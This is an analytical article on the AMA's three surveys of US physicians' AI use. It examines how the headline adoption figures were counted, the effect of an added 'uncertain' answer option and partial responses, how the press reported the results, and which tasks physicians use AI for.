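# Growth in physician AI use across the AMA's 2023, 2024 and 2026 surveys

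## Who the AMA surveyed, when and how

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of physicians in the United States, has surveyed US physicians three times about artificial intelligence (AI). It reported that 38% used AI in August 2023, 66% in November 2024 and 81% in January and February 2026. The 2024 and 2026 figures include physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers, as well as those who named a task they use AI for.

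The AMA's numbers come from between 1,081 and 1,692 doctors per round who chose to answer a questionnaire, and the AMA changed some of its survey rules between rounds. News outlets usually repeat the results as facts about American doctors in general.

### The AMA and its interest in AI

The AMA has preferred the term "augmented intelligence", which it also shortens to AI, since it passed its first policy on the subject in 2018. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to 'augmented intelligence,' not 'artificial intelligence,' in new policy* quoted a report to the AMA's board, which reasoned that what matters in health care is how much clinicians' decisions improve when they work with these systems. In the AMA's announcement of the policy, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld spoke of combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician". The term refers to the same technology as "artificial intelligence"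 but expresses a position on what that technology should be for. In its report on the first survey, the AMA (2023) defined augmented intelligence as what people commonly call artificial intelligence, with uses ranging from insight for clinical decisions to relief from time-consuming tasks.

The AMA has a substantial financial interest in how AI enters medicine. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, it passed 300,000 dues-paying members that year, but dues brought in only $33 million of its $536.4 million in revenue. Books and coding products contributed $267.5 million after direct costs, and licensed data and credentialing products another $51.4 million. The AMA owns CPT, the set of codes US physicians use to describe their services when billing. Its page *Augmented intelligence in medicine* points readers to a CPT appendix that classifies AI services and to an advisory group on coding and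 payment for digital medicine.

The AMA also lobbies on AI. Its federal *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025 lists subjects including payment for AI services, AI in prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment) and the use of neural data. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reported that AMA delegates voted in June 2026 for policies meant to stop AI from replacing physicians' judgment. Some of the survey questions address the same issues, such as who should be liable when an AI tool makes an error.

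The AMA uses the survey results in this work. Its annual report said its research helps make it "an authoritative resource for policymakers, journalists and academic institutions". The report printed the two-in-three figure from the 2024 survey beside the launch of the AMA's new Center for Digital Health and AI, which later produced the 2026 survey. An interest of this kind is more likely to affect which questions the AMA asks and which number it puts in the press release than how it counts the answers, and none of this is evidence that anyone miscounted. The AMA also prints the wording of its main questions and the number of people who answered them, which is more than many trade groups do.

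### The three waves

A wave is one round of the survey, named here by the year physicians answered it. A use case is one of the listed tasks that physicians could report using AI for.

| Wave | Field dates | Date on report | Announced | Respondents | Use cases listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | August 2023 | November 2023 | 14 December 2023 | 1,081 | 15 |
| 2024 | November 2024 | February 2025 | 12 February 2025 | 1,183 | 15 |
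| 2026 | 15 January to 2 February 2026 | March 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 1,692 | 17 |

The announcement dates come partly from press coverage. DAIC's *AMA: Physicians Enthusiastic but Cautious About Healthcare AI* (2023), which carried the first announcement, is dated 14 December. Southwick (2025), in *Two out of three doctors say they're using AI*, wrote on Thursday 13 February that the AMA had released the second set of results on Wednesday. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* gives Thursday as the release day for the third set, and an AMA press roundup (2026) lists a Forbes story on the results from Thursday 12 March.

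The AMA has published all three reports at the same web address, each replacing the last. An old link to the 2023 results may therefore open a later report, and only the date on the title page reliably shows which report it is.

The AMA's survey is "near-annual", as Fierce Healthcare puts it, because there was no 2025 wave. The AMA's press release on the latest wave, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, calls it "an annual survey since 2023". About 15 months separate the first two waves and about 14 months the second and third, so the rises of 28 and 15 percentage points can be compared without much adjustment for time. They work out to roughly 22 and 13 points a year, before adjusting for the change in what the AMA counts as use.

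The AMA modeled the 2023 questionnaire on its earlier digital health research but shifted the focus to AI. This is probably why it also asked physicians how much say they have in their practice's technology decisions and how quickly they generally adopt new technology. The 2024 and 2026 surveys kept much of the core questionnaire, and in 2026 the AMA added questions on patients' use of AI, training and the loss of skills. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) says that changes to the questionnaire "limit strict comparability across all survey waves".

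For the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the AMA drew its sample from its Physician Professional Data file, a database of US physicians that includes non-members. That is a good starting point, since a survey of members alone would leave out a large part of the profession. Both surveys ran on Qualtrics, an online survey platform. The AMA did not name the platform or the source of its sample for 2026, though it may well have used the same file again.

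### Who answered

The AMA counted 420 of its 1,081 respondents in 2023 as primary care physicians and 661 as specialists. Its February 2025 report on the 2024 survey lists 464 primary care physicians and 719 specialists. The split was 39% to 61% in both surveys, so a change in the mix of primary care physicians and specialists can't explain differences between their results.

The 2023 respondents were all either practice owners (305) or employed physicians (776). In 2024, 307 were owners and 724 were employed, which leaves 152 of the 1,183 respondents in neither group. The share of owners fell from 28% in 2023 to 26% in 2024 and 23% in 2026.

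The AMA described its 2026 sample in more detail but with different categories:

| Specialty group, 2026 | Share | Practice setting, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 25% | Group practice | 38% |
| Hospital-based specialties | 20% | Hospital | 24% |
| Medical specialties | 15% | Solo practice | 11% |
| Surgical specialties | 13% | Medical school | 9% |
| Pediatrics | 10% | Other or not specified | 17% |
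| Psychiatry and behavioral health | 8% | | |
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 6% | | |
| Other or not specified | 3% | | |

The median respondent had 20 years in practice after residency and fellowship, spent 35 hours a week on direct patient care and worked in a practice of 26 physicians. The South accounted for 35% of the sample, and the other three regions for 21% or 22% each.

The share of the sample listed as primary care fell from 39% in 2023 to 25% in 2026, but much of that drop may come from how the AMA grouped specialties. The 2026 profile lists pediatrics separately, and many definitions of primary care include general pediatricians. Adding pediatrics brings the 2026 share to 35%, and adding obstetrics and gynecology as well brings it to 41%. The AMA did not print a definition of primary care beside the 2023 counts, so it isn't possible to tell how much the mix of specialties changed.

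The 2023 report has one more description of the sample, and it bears on who tends to answer a survey like this. The AMA asked physicians to compare themselves with others in their specialty. Some 17% said they love new technologies and are among the first to use them, and another 32% said they adopt them before most of their peers. Only 14% put themselves at the slow end, as skeptics or as among the last to adopt. In a cross-section of physicians who judged themselves accurately, the fast and slow groups should be closer in size. Either doctors flatter themselves on this point or the survey attracted people who like technology, and quite possibly both. (The AMA's own label for everyone outside the two fast groups is "tech averse". That takes in the 37% who said they adopt new technologies when their peers do, which is a strange thing to call averse.)

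### Base sizes and partial responses

Each percentage in the reports is a share of the people who answered that question, and the number of those people is called the base size. In 2023, nearly every question had the full base of 1,081 respondents because the AMA kept only finished questionnaires. The main exception was a follow-up question on types of evidence, which 378 people answered.

In 2026 the AMA also accepted partial responses, counting the answers physicians gave even if they didn't finish the questionnaire. Fierce Healthcare noted that participants no longer had to answer every question. The number of respondents in the AMA's 2026 report therefore varies by question. All 1,692 answered the question on whether AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients, but only 1,342 answered the question on which use cases they have taken up, and 1,163 the question on loss of skills.

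The 81% figure is based on answers from 1,342 of the 1,692 people in the often-quoted sample. The other 350, about a fifth, gave no answer. If the AMA put the skills question to everyone, at most 1,163 physicians answered the whole survey. By the standard of the earlier waves, the 2026 wave may have been no larger than the one in 2024.

We don't know how the missing 350 would have answered. If 60% of them used AI, the figure for the whole sample would be about 77% instead of 81%. If none of them did, it would be 64%.

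The new rule seems unlikely to have created the rise, though. In 2023 and 2024, the AMA excluded people who didn't finish the survey. If people who finish a long survey about AI are keener on AI than those who give up, the old rule would have raised the earlier figures, and the true rise would be slightly larger than the published one.

### Sampling error

Sampling error is the uncertainty in a percentage that comes from asking a sample instead of every physician. Under simple random sampling, where each physician has the same chance of ending up in the sample, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Here p is the share and n the base size. For the 2023 headline figure:

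1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 1,081) ≈ 0.029

The 38% in 2023 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, for a range of roughly 35% to 41%. The same calculation gives a margin of just under 3 points for the 66% in 2024 and about 2 points for the 81% in 2026.

A comparison between two waves is subject to the sampling error in both. The margin of error is about 4 points for the rise from 38% to 66% and between 3 and 4 points for the rise from 66% to 81%, so sampling error can't explain either rise. It could easily explain a change of 2 or 3 points on another question, and press releases do report changes that small. For example, the AMA's *Physician enthusiasm grows for health care AI* describes a move from 56% to 57% between 2023 and 2024 as "up slightly", although the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points.

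Margins of error are wider for subgroups. For the 305 practice owners surveyed in 2023, a result of 38% would have a margin of more than 5 points. Psychiatry and behavioral health made up 8% of the 2026 sample, or about 135 people, and a result near 50% in that group would have a margin of about 8 points.

### What the AMA has not published

These margins cover only random sampling error. They don't account for differences between the physicians who answered and those who didn't, and the reports don't include enough information to check for such differences. The AMA has not said how many physicians it invited in any wave, so the response rates are unknown. It also has not said whether it weighted the results, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matched the profession in specialty, age or region.

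Weighting is probably the smaller worry. If primary care physicians and specialists differed by 10 points in their use of AI, and the primary care share of the sample really fell from 39% to 25%, the overall figure would move by 1.4 points, which is trivial compared with the 43-point rise.

The missing response rate matters more. Participation was voluntary, and physicians who already use AI have more reason to answer a questionnaire about it than those who have never thought about it. Physicians who strongly dislike AI may be just as eager to reply, so the bias could run in either direction. If users were 1.5 times as likely to respond as non-users, a survey result of 38% would correspond to a true figure of about 29%, and a result of 81% to about 74%. Both results would be too high by much more than the sampling margin, but the true rise would be about 45 points, close to the 43 points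 in the surveys.

The trend is therefore more reliable than the level in any single survey, as long as interest in AI skewed who responded by about the same amount each time. This is hard to judge because AI was a far more familiar topic among doctors in early 2026 than in the summer of 2023, which could have drawn in more indifferent doctors or more enthusiasts, and because the AMA has not said how it recruited its 2026 respondents.

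## How the share of physicians using AI is counted

The AMA's adoption rate comes from a single question, which asked physicians to say which of "these AI use cases", if any, they "currently incorporate into your practice". Physicians could select as many as applied from a list of tasks, ranging from writing visit notes to predicting how many staff a practice will need.

The AMA used the same wording in 2023 and 2026. Margaret Lozovatsky, the AMA's vice president of digital health innovations, gave the 2024 wording as "the following use cases", without the word "AI", in *Opportunities & Tensions* (2025), the slides from a June 2025 presentation of the results. The whole survey was about AI, so the missing word can't have mattered much.

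The AMA changed the answer options between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. In 2023, a physician who didn't tick any of the tasks could only choose "None of the above". In 2024, the AMA added an option for physicians who were unsure which AI use cases their practice offers. That option is the main reason the trend is hard to interpret.

### From tick-box to percentage

The AMA's headline figure for 2026 includes every respondent except those who tick "None of the above". It includes "explicit AI use", which the AMA defines as selecting one or more named use cases. A physician who uses AI only to draft visit notes therefore counts the same as one who ticks ten boxes. The figure also includes physicians who pick the uncertain option, though that answer isn't explicit use. A physician might pick it if their hospital group has bought several AI products and they don't know which of them have reached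 the clinic.

The AMA published all the parts of the sum in 2026, in a chart covering the three waves:

| Wave | Named use | Uncertain | None | Headline figure | Base size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38% | Not an option | 62% | 38% | 1,081 |
| 2024 | 48% | 18% | 34% | 66% | 1,183 |
| 2026 | 72% | 9% | 19% | 81% | 1,342 |

In 2024, about 568 physicians named a use for AI, 213 were uncertain and 402 reported no use. The 66% figure for that year includes the uncertain group, so more than a quarter of the roughly 781 physicians it counts as users had not named a use. In 2026, about 966 named a use, 121 were uncertain and 255 reported no use.

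The AMA writes in its notes on method that it reports uncertain responses "separately as a measure of awareness and visibility". This is sensible, and the chart shows them separately, but the large "81%" printed beside the chart includes them.

The sum is defensible because it equals the share of physicians who did not tick "None of the above", and by that description the AMA has applied one rule to all three waves. Some uncertain physicians surely do use AI, perhaps through a feature of their records software that nobody has pointed out to them. But in 2023 an unsure physician had to either name a task or tick "None of the above" and be counted as a non-user. In 2024 the same physician could have answered that they were unsure and counted toward the 66%.

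The uncertain option also refers to what the practice offers, while the rest of the question is about what the physician incorporates. A physician could not know what AI the hospital has bought and still be quite sure of never having used any of it.

### When adoption grew fastest

The AMA's headline figure for physician AI use rose by 28 points between 2023 and 2024 and by 15 points between 2024 and 2026. The share of physicians who named a task they use AI for rose by 10 points and then by 24. Growth after 2024 therefore slowed in the headline figure but sped up in the second measure.

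Named use grew by about 8 points a year between the 2023 and 2024 surveys and 21 points a year between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, after adjusting for the slightly different gaps between them. The contrast is sharper relative to the share of physicians who named no use. That share fell by about a sixth, from 62% to 52%, by 2024, and then by nearly half, to 28%, by early 2026.

Both rises in named use are well outside sampling error. The usual 95% margin is about 4 points on the first and just under 4 on the second. Comparing the two rises with each other takes a little more work, because the 2024 result enters both of them. The gap between the rises is the 2026 share, minus twice the 2024 share, plus the 2023 share, so the error in the 2024 survey counts double:

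1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,342 + 4 × 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,183 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 1,081) ≈ 0.068

The later rise in named use was 14 points larger than the earlier one, give or take 7. In the headline figure, the later rise was 13 points smaller, also give or take about 7. Both differences are fairly clear by the usual statistical standard, but they are in opposite directions. A bigger sample would not have resolved this, because the two series count different people as users.

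In *Artificial intelligence survey*, an AMA podcast episode on the 2024 wave, Lozovatsky compared 38% in 2023 with 66% in 2024 and reported never having seen use of a technology grow so quickly within a year, except perhaps during COVID. But 18 of those 28 points came from an answer option that the 2023 survey did not include. Lozovatsky's prediction that many of these tools would become "table stakes" over the following year has held up much better, since named use rose by half between November 2024 and early 2026.

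*2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025), an article on the AMA's website, put the increase from 38% to 66% at 78%. Those figures give an increase of 74%, or at most 77% allowing for rounding. Named use grew by about 26% over the same period. From 2023 to 2026, the headline figure slightly more than doubled, while named use grew by a factor of 1.9. Both series therefore show use roughly doubling, and they differ far more in the timing of the growth than in its total.

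### What the uncertain physicians would have answered

Named use may undercount AI users in the 2024 and 2026 surveys. Some physicians who chose the uncertain option might have ticked a task if, as in 2023, that option had not been offered. If so, comparing 48% with 38% understates the early growth.

How much this matters depends on how many of them there were. Let s be the share of uncertain physicians who would have named a use if the option had been missing, and suppose for now that it was the same in both years. On the 2023 questionnaire, named use would then have been 48 + 18s in 2024 and 72 + 9s in 2026. The rises in percentage points become:

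- 2023 to 2024: 10 + 18s
- 2024 to 2026: 24 − 9s

They are equal when 27s = 14, which makes s about 52%. Below that, the later rise is larger.

| Share who would have named a use (s) | Rise, 2023 to 2024 | Rise, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 24 points |
| 25% | 14.5 points | 21.8 points |
| 50% | 19 points | 19.5 points |
| 75% | 23.5 points | 17.3 points |
| 100% | 28 points | 15 points |

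The bottom row is the AMA's headline series. Reading it as a trend in use assumes that every uncertain physician would otherwise have named a task. The top row is named use as published, which assumes that none of them would have. Neither assumption is very believable.

The share s of uncertain physicians who would have named a use may have differed between 2024 and 2026. By 2026, physicians had had another 14 months to learn what was in their software, and those still uncertain may have been a different kind of physician. If none of the uncertain physicians in 2026 would have named a use, the later rise is larger than the earlier one only if s in 2024 was below 39%. If all of them would have, that limit rises to 64%. The second period was also slightly shorter, so in percentage points per month, and with the same s in both years, the later growth is faster unless s exceeds about 57%.

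Sampling error makes the threshold quite imprecise. The estimated gap between the rises in named use is 14 points, but the low end of its margin of error is 7. If the true gap were 7 points, an s of about a quarter would be enough to close it.

### How sure physicians were in 2024

The AMA has never asked uncertain physicians what they would have ticked otherwise. It did ask two related questions in 2024, about how far physicians were "aware of currently using AI-enabled tools in your practice". One was about clinical uses and the other about administrative ones. Lozovatsky gave the full results:

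| Answer in 2024 | Clinical tools | Administrative tools |
|---|---|---|
| Certain they use them | 32% | 25% |
| Believe they use them, but not entirely sure | 13% | 14% |
| Unsure | 14% | 21% |
| Believe they don't use them, but not entirely sure | 15% | 19% |
| Certain they don't use them | 26% | 21% |

Among physicians, 42% were not certain whether they used clinical AI tools, and 54% were not certain whether they used administrative ones. Much of the AI in a medical practice works inside other software, on tasks such as sorting messages or suggesting billing codes, and physicians may have no reason to notice it. Office staff handle much of the administrative work, which may explain why more physicians were uncertain about those tools.

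The answers also give a rough idea of s, because some physicians leaned one way without being sure. On clinical tools, 13% of the sample leaned toward thinking they used them and 15% toward thinking they didn't, so 46% of the leaners leaned toward use. On administrative tools, 42% did. If the uncertain physicians on the adoption question split about the same way, s would be around 45%. The two rises would then be about 18 and 20 points, too close to tell which was larger.

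The real s is probably lower than that. To count as a user in 2023, a physician had to pick a particular task from the list, and physicians with only a vague belief that the system included AI wouldn't have known which one to pick. Many of them would have found it easier to answer "None of the above." But this is a guess about how people fill in forms, and the leaners may not resemble the physicians who chose the uncertain option.

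The certainty questions also suggest that the uncertain option missed some physicians who were unsure whether they used AI. Only 21% were certain that they used no administrative AI tools, so at most 21% could have been certain that they used neither kind. But 34% ticked "None of the above" on the adoption question. So at least 13% of the sample reported no use case but either were unsure whether they used AI or believed they used a tool that they did not find on the list. Named use may well understate how many physicians had AI in their work in 2024.

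It was probably too low in 2023 as well, and for the trend that is important. Unsure physicians in 2023 who ticked "None" included some who really were using AI. Suppose they made up 5% of that year's sample. True use in 2023 would have been 43%, and the first rise would shrink by 5 points. For the earlier growth to match the later growth, about 70% of uncertain physicians in 2024 and 2026 would have to have been real users. (The 5% is only an illustration, and the calculation ignores hidden users among the later "None" answers.)

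The later rise in named use could also overstate the growth in actual use. The net increase of 24 points consists of a 15-point fall in "None" and a 9-point fall in uncertain responses. Some of those 9 points may reflect physicians who were already using AI, such as a transcription feature, and only later learned that it was AI. The AMA acknowledges that changes between waves may partly reflect better "awareness and recognition" of AI tools.

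Adoption more likely than not grew faster after November 2024 than before, though an even pace would also fit the data. An early surge followed by a slowdown is less plausible, because it would require well over half of the uncertain physicians to have been users, and the answers to the certainty questions are weak evidence against that.

### Who was left out in 2026

The 2026 result is uncertain because 350 respondents didn't answer the adoption question. If none of them used AI, the 966 physicians who named a use would make up 57% of the full sample, and if all 350 did, the share of users would be 78%.

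Even at the floor of 57%, named use would have risen 9 points from 48% in 2024, slightly less than the 10-point rise before it. The later rise is the larger one if more than about 4% of the missing physicians would have named a use. If they used AI at the overall rate of 2024, which seems a fairly cautious assumption, named use would be 67% and the later rise 19 points.

In 2026, 1,692 people answered the question on whether AI helps patient care, 1,603 rated its likely effects, 1,490 rated what would help adoption, 1,419 answered the question on training, 1,342 answered the adoption question, 1,262 answered the one on burnout and 1,163 answered the one on loss of skills. These differences suggest that people abandoned a long questionnaire at different points. If so, most of the 350 missing physicians stopped before they reached the adoption question, rather than skipping it because they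 had nothing to report. They could still be less interested in AI than the people who continued.

The AMA could check whether the missing answers about professional AI use skew its adoption rate. It also asked respondents how often they use AI outside work, and 1,685 answered, including at least 343 who did not answer about professional use. If this group uses AI outside work about as often as the other respondents, the missing answers probably don't skew the rate much. The AMA has not published that comparison. It also has not published the 2026 adoption rate among physicians who finished the survey, which would be the closest match to the earlier surveys.

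The longer list of tasks is a smaller problem. In 2026 the AMA added patient-facing clinical chatbots and virtual patient simulations for training. A physician who used AI only for one of these would have ticked "None of the above" in 2024 but counts as a user in 2026. The AMA hasn't said how many physicians this applies to. It published 2026 rates for seven tasks, the lowest being 17%, and neither new task is among them. Most physicians who use a clinical chatbot presumably use AI for something else too, so the additions are unlikely to have raised named use by more than a few percentage points.

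The AMA states in the first line of the summary that use has doubled. On the last page of the 2026 report, it warns about comparing the surveys because of the new answer option and the new tasks.

### How the AMA and the press described the figure

The AMA has described the headline figure in several ways, some of them wrong. In its February 2025 report, it presented the 66% as physicians who use at least one of the 15 listed use cases. Lozovatsky repeated that description in June, and Henry also described these physicians as using AI for one or more of 15 tasks. But by the AMA's later breakdown, only 48% had selected any of the 15. In its press release on the 2024 wave, the AMA said only that "about three in five (66%)" physicians use AI in their practice, although 66% is closer to two in three. None of these accounts mentioned that 18% of the sample had given an uncertain response.

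In 2026 the AMA published the breakdown but announced the results with the larger number, 81%. The chart in the AMA's report labels this group as physicians "reporting any awareness or use", though some of them had said they didn't know which tools their practice offers. The report's summary says they "currently use AI in a professional context". The AMA's 2026 press release states that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices", and O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, wrote on the AMA's website of an "81% use rate". The 72% appears in neither.

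A reporter working from the press release would have had no reason to suspect that the 81% figure was a sum. Fierce Healthcare reported that 81% of physicians currently use AI professionally, which is close to the wording of the AMA's summary. Becker's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* described more than four in five physicians as "regularly using AI", although the AMA did not ask how regularly they used it. The article later repeats the AMA's phrase "awareness or use", which is incompatible with its earlier description of the same figure.

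EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) gives both figures, interpreting the 81% as physicians whose organization uses AI in some capacity and the 72% as those with at least one known use case. The interpretation of the 72% is correct. The interpretation of the 81% is a reasonable guess at what the AMA could have meant, but a physician who is unsure what the practice offers hasn't reported that it offers anything.

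The best account of the trend is in TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI*, which gave the share of physicians using AI as 38%, 48% and 72% and left the 81% out. Someone had evidently read the chart. (The article also gives the sample as 2,051 physicians, where the AMA's report has 1,692. It doesn't explain the difference.)

The "uncertain" response has also caused confusion. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Use Among Physicians Has Doubled, AMA Survey Finds* reported that physicians' "uncertainty about AI" fell from 18% to 9%, and listed this among the signs that doctors feel more positive about the technology. But the response doesn't measure how physicians feel about AI, since they can be enthusiastic or skeptical whether or not they know what their hospital has installed.

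For most purposes, 72% is the better figure to quote for 2026. It is the share of responding physicians who named at least one AI use case in their practice. The 81% figure is accurate only with a description such as "physicians who did not report having no AI use case", which few people would repeat when quoting it.

### What "incorporate into your practice" leaves open

Even counting the physicians who name a specific use is a loose measure, because the same answer can represent very different amounts of AI use. A physician who has software draft the notes for every visit counts the same as one who asked AI for a research summary last month. The question has no time frame beyond "currently" and doesn't measure the share of patients or working hours that involve AI.

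The adoption question counts physicians who use AI at work every day together with those who use it about once a month, but the AMA has asked about frequency in other survey questions. In 2023, 5% of physicians said they often used ChatGPT or another commercial language model in their professional lives, 17% said they did so occasionally, and another 6% had tried one and didn't intend to use it again. In 2026, the question on personal use offered five answers from "never" to "daily", and 35% of physicians reported daily use while 12% reported using AI about once a month.

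Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported in November that more than half of respondents to a survey by Doximity, an online network for physicians, said they use AI daily. Reporting daily use is a much stronger statement than reporting having incorporated a use case, but Doximity's respondents and questions differed from the AMA's.

The words "your practice" are also ambiguous, since they can mean how a physician works or the organization the physician works in. This matters little for a task like looking up research, which nobody else is likely to do on the physician's behalf. But the list also includes customer service chatbots for patients and tools for predicting staffing needs, which a hospital can run without a given physician ever using them. A physician who has heard of the chatbot might reasonably tick the box. In 2026 the AMA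 told respondents to answer based on their primary practice environment, which if anything encourages the organizational reading. The AMA also notes that it did not verify which tools organizations had deployed.

The question also doesn't separate tools that physicians chose from tools that arrived with a software update. In the 2024 survey, according to Lozovatsky, 29% of physicians reported having no influence on their practice's technology decisions, up from 20% in 2023, and another 36% said that their practice considers their opinion but gives them no direct influence. If a health system turns on an AI note-writing feature for all its doctors, hundreds of them could move from "None of the above" to a named use in a week, whether or not they wanted the feature.

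## What physicians use AI for, and how many tasks each reports

The most common use of AI that US physicians report is summarizing medical research and standards of care. In early 2026, 39% of those who answered the AMA's adoption question reported this use, up from 6% in 2023, when nine of the other 14 tasks listed were more common.

The AMA published 2026 rates for seven of the 17 tasks. It printed only their names, so the descriptions here are approximate.

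| Task | What the AI does | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Rise, 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research summaries | Answers a clinical question from studies and guidelines | 6% | 13% | 39% | 33 points |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | Drafts advice for a patient going home, a treatment plan or a note on the patient's condition | 14% | 20% | 30% | 16 points |
| Billing codes, medical charts and visit notes | Writes up a visit, sometimes from a recording, or suggests codes for the bill | 13% | 21% | 28% | 15 points |
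| Chart summaries | Condenses a long patient record | 8% | 12% | 28% | 20 points |
| Draft replies to patients | Suggests an answer to a message sent through the practice's website or app | 5% | 9% | 19% | 14 points |
| Translation | Translates for patients who speak another language | 11% | 14% | 18% | 7 points |
| Assistive diagnosis | Suggests what a patient's symptoms, test results or scans may mean | 11% | 12% | 17% | 6 points |

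Each of these rises has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so sampling error can't explain any of them. The task rates are easier to compare across surveys than the headline figure, because physicians who chose the uncertain option don't count toward any task.

The rates are shares of all physicians who answered, including those who don't use AI. Henry introduced the 2024 rates as if they described only physicians who use AI, which would make every task look rarer than it was. The AMA's chart of the 2026 results labels the growth in research summaries "+33%", but a rise from 6% to 39% is 33 percentage points, as O'Reilly wrote, and means that the share grew more than sixfold.

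Physicians' use of AI grew faster after November 2024 for most tasks. Use for research summaries rose 7 percentage points between the 2023 and 2024 surveys and 26 points between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, while use for chart summaries rose 4 points and then 16. Visit documentation was the exception, rising 8 points and then 7. It was the most common task in 2024 but joint third by 2026.

Several of the categories overlap. A physician who uses an AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note, could reasonably tick both "visit notes" and "progress notes", and perhaps discharge instructions too. The number of tasks a physician reports therefore doesn't measure how many AI products they use.

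### Why research summaries grew fastest

In August 2023, 22% of physicians used ChatGPT or a similar model at work at least occasionally, but only 6% reported using AI for research summaries, so having a chatbot evidently didn't lead many doctors to rely on AI for medical evidence.

By 2026 physicians also had tools built for that purpose. The best known is OpenEvidence. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, describe it as a search aid that answers plain-language questions, including ones with details of a patient's case. Its answers include references. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen collection of sources and a language model combines the results with what it learned in training. The sources include the *New England Journal of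 Medicine* and the JAMA Network journals. Verified US clinicians have free, unlimited access.

OpenEvidence's growth fits the timing of the AMA's results well. By its own count, the company handled about 358,000 consultations by verified US physicians in July 2024 and over 8.5 million a month a year later. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, put the September 2025 number at roughly 15 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence scores $200M, 3 months after series B, boosting valuation to $6B*. The AMA ran its 2024 survey four months after the first of these counts and its 2026 survey four months after the last. The company released the figures while raising money, and they count questions rather than physicians, so a few heavy users could account for many of them. Even allowing generously for both problems, the increase between the two surveys would still be very large.

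The New York Times article *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026) cited a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service for doctors. The survey found that 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT.

Bagla and colleagues surveyed hospitalists, clinicians who care for patients during a hospital stay, at one large teaching hospital in August and September 2025. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool, but 36 of the 54 respondents used AI in their clinical work. Of these users, 28 named OpenEvidence and four named ChatGPT. One hospital can't represent the whole country, but the survey shows that this kind of AI can spread without an employer buying it.

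Research summaries may have overtaken documentation mainly because doctors can start asking AI research questions on their phones, while AI chart summaries generally have to wait until the health system approves and installs a tool. Bagla and colleagues point out that clinicians can't adopt AI on their own for tasks that need deep integration with their organization's electronic records.

Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine* (2026) reports a similar rise. Between March–April 2025 and the winter of 2025–26, the share of surveyed physicians using AI to search the literature rose from 22% to 35%, and the share using voice-based documentation rose from 20% to 29%. The winter figures are close to the AMA's 39% for research summaries and 28% for visit documentation. Doximity surveyed its own members in 15 specialties and warns that the results may not generalize, so the match may be partly luck.

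The AMA has a commercial connection to this use of AI. O'Reilly noted that the JAMA Network, the AMA's family of journals, signed an agreement in 2025 that lets OpenEvidence draw on the full text of its articles. The connection is relevant to the AMA's finding that research summaries are physicians' top use of AI, but it gives little reason to doubt the number. Doximity, which offers a rival product, found nearly the same thing. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* lists that product, Doximity Ask, beside OpenEvidence among the tools clinicians use.

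O'Reilly also repeated OpenEvidence's estimate that 40% of US doctors use its tool every day. That is hard to reconcile with the AMA's survey, in which 39% of physicians reported using any AI for research summaries, however often. Either the estimate is too high for the physicians the AMA surveyed, or many doctors who use such tools selected a different task or none.

### Why reported use for diagnosis grew so little

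Assistive diagnosis was the task physicians knew best in 2023, when half said they were very or somewhat familiar with it. It tied with translation as the third most common use that year, but by 2026 it had the lowest usage rate of the seven published. Its use rose 1 point from 2023 to 2024, which is well within sampling error, and 5 points from 2024 to 2026, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

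Part of the explanation is probably that physicians get diagnostic help from AI and report it as something else. When Bagla and colleagues asked the 36 AI users in their survey about particular clinical tasks, 31 said they used AI to generate differential diagnoses (lists of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms), and 26 said they used it to help confirm a diagnosis they already suspected. On the AMA's questionnaire, someone who asks OpenEvidence what could cause a fever and a rash might tick "assistive diagnosis", "summaries of medical research" or both. Physicians may also take "assistive diagnosis" to mean specialized software, such as a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and not count typing questions into a search tool.

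Nearly all the hospitalists who used AI for diagnosis could have done so rarely, since most reported using it in under a quarter of cases for every task. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reported that diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of OpenEvidence queries, so diagnosis is a regular use of the tool but far from the main one.

Physicians also seem more cautious about AI that interprets medical images or test results. In Doximity's survey, 58% were interested in it, compared with 87% for AI literature search. Physicians' most common concern was the accuracy and reliability of AI output, named by 71%. Errors in a research summary can also be serious, but a doctor can check the summary against the cited article. To check a program's reading of a scan, the doctor has to read the scan again, which removes much of the benefit.

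In 2023, 59% of physicians rated assistive diagnosis as highly or somewhat relevant to their practice, compared with 74% for visit documentation and 61% for research summaries. Relevance alone therefore doesn't explain why the use of AI for research summaries grew by 33 percentage points while its use for assistive diagnosis grew by 6.

### The average number of tasks

The AMA reports that the average number of AI use cases rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026. These averages include physicians who use no AI, so they don't show that the typical AI user went from one task to two. Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026) correctly described them as use cases "per physician".

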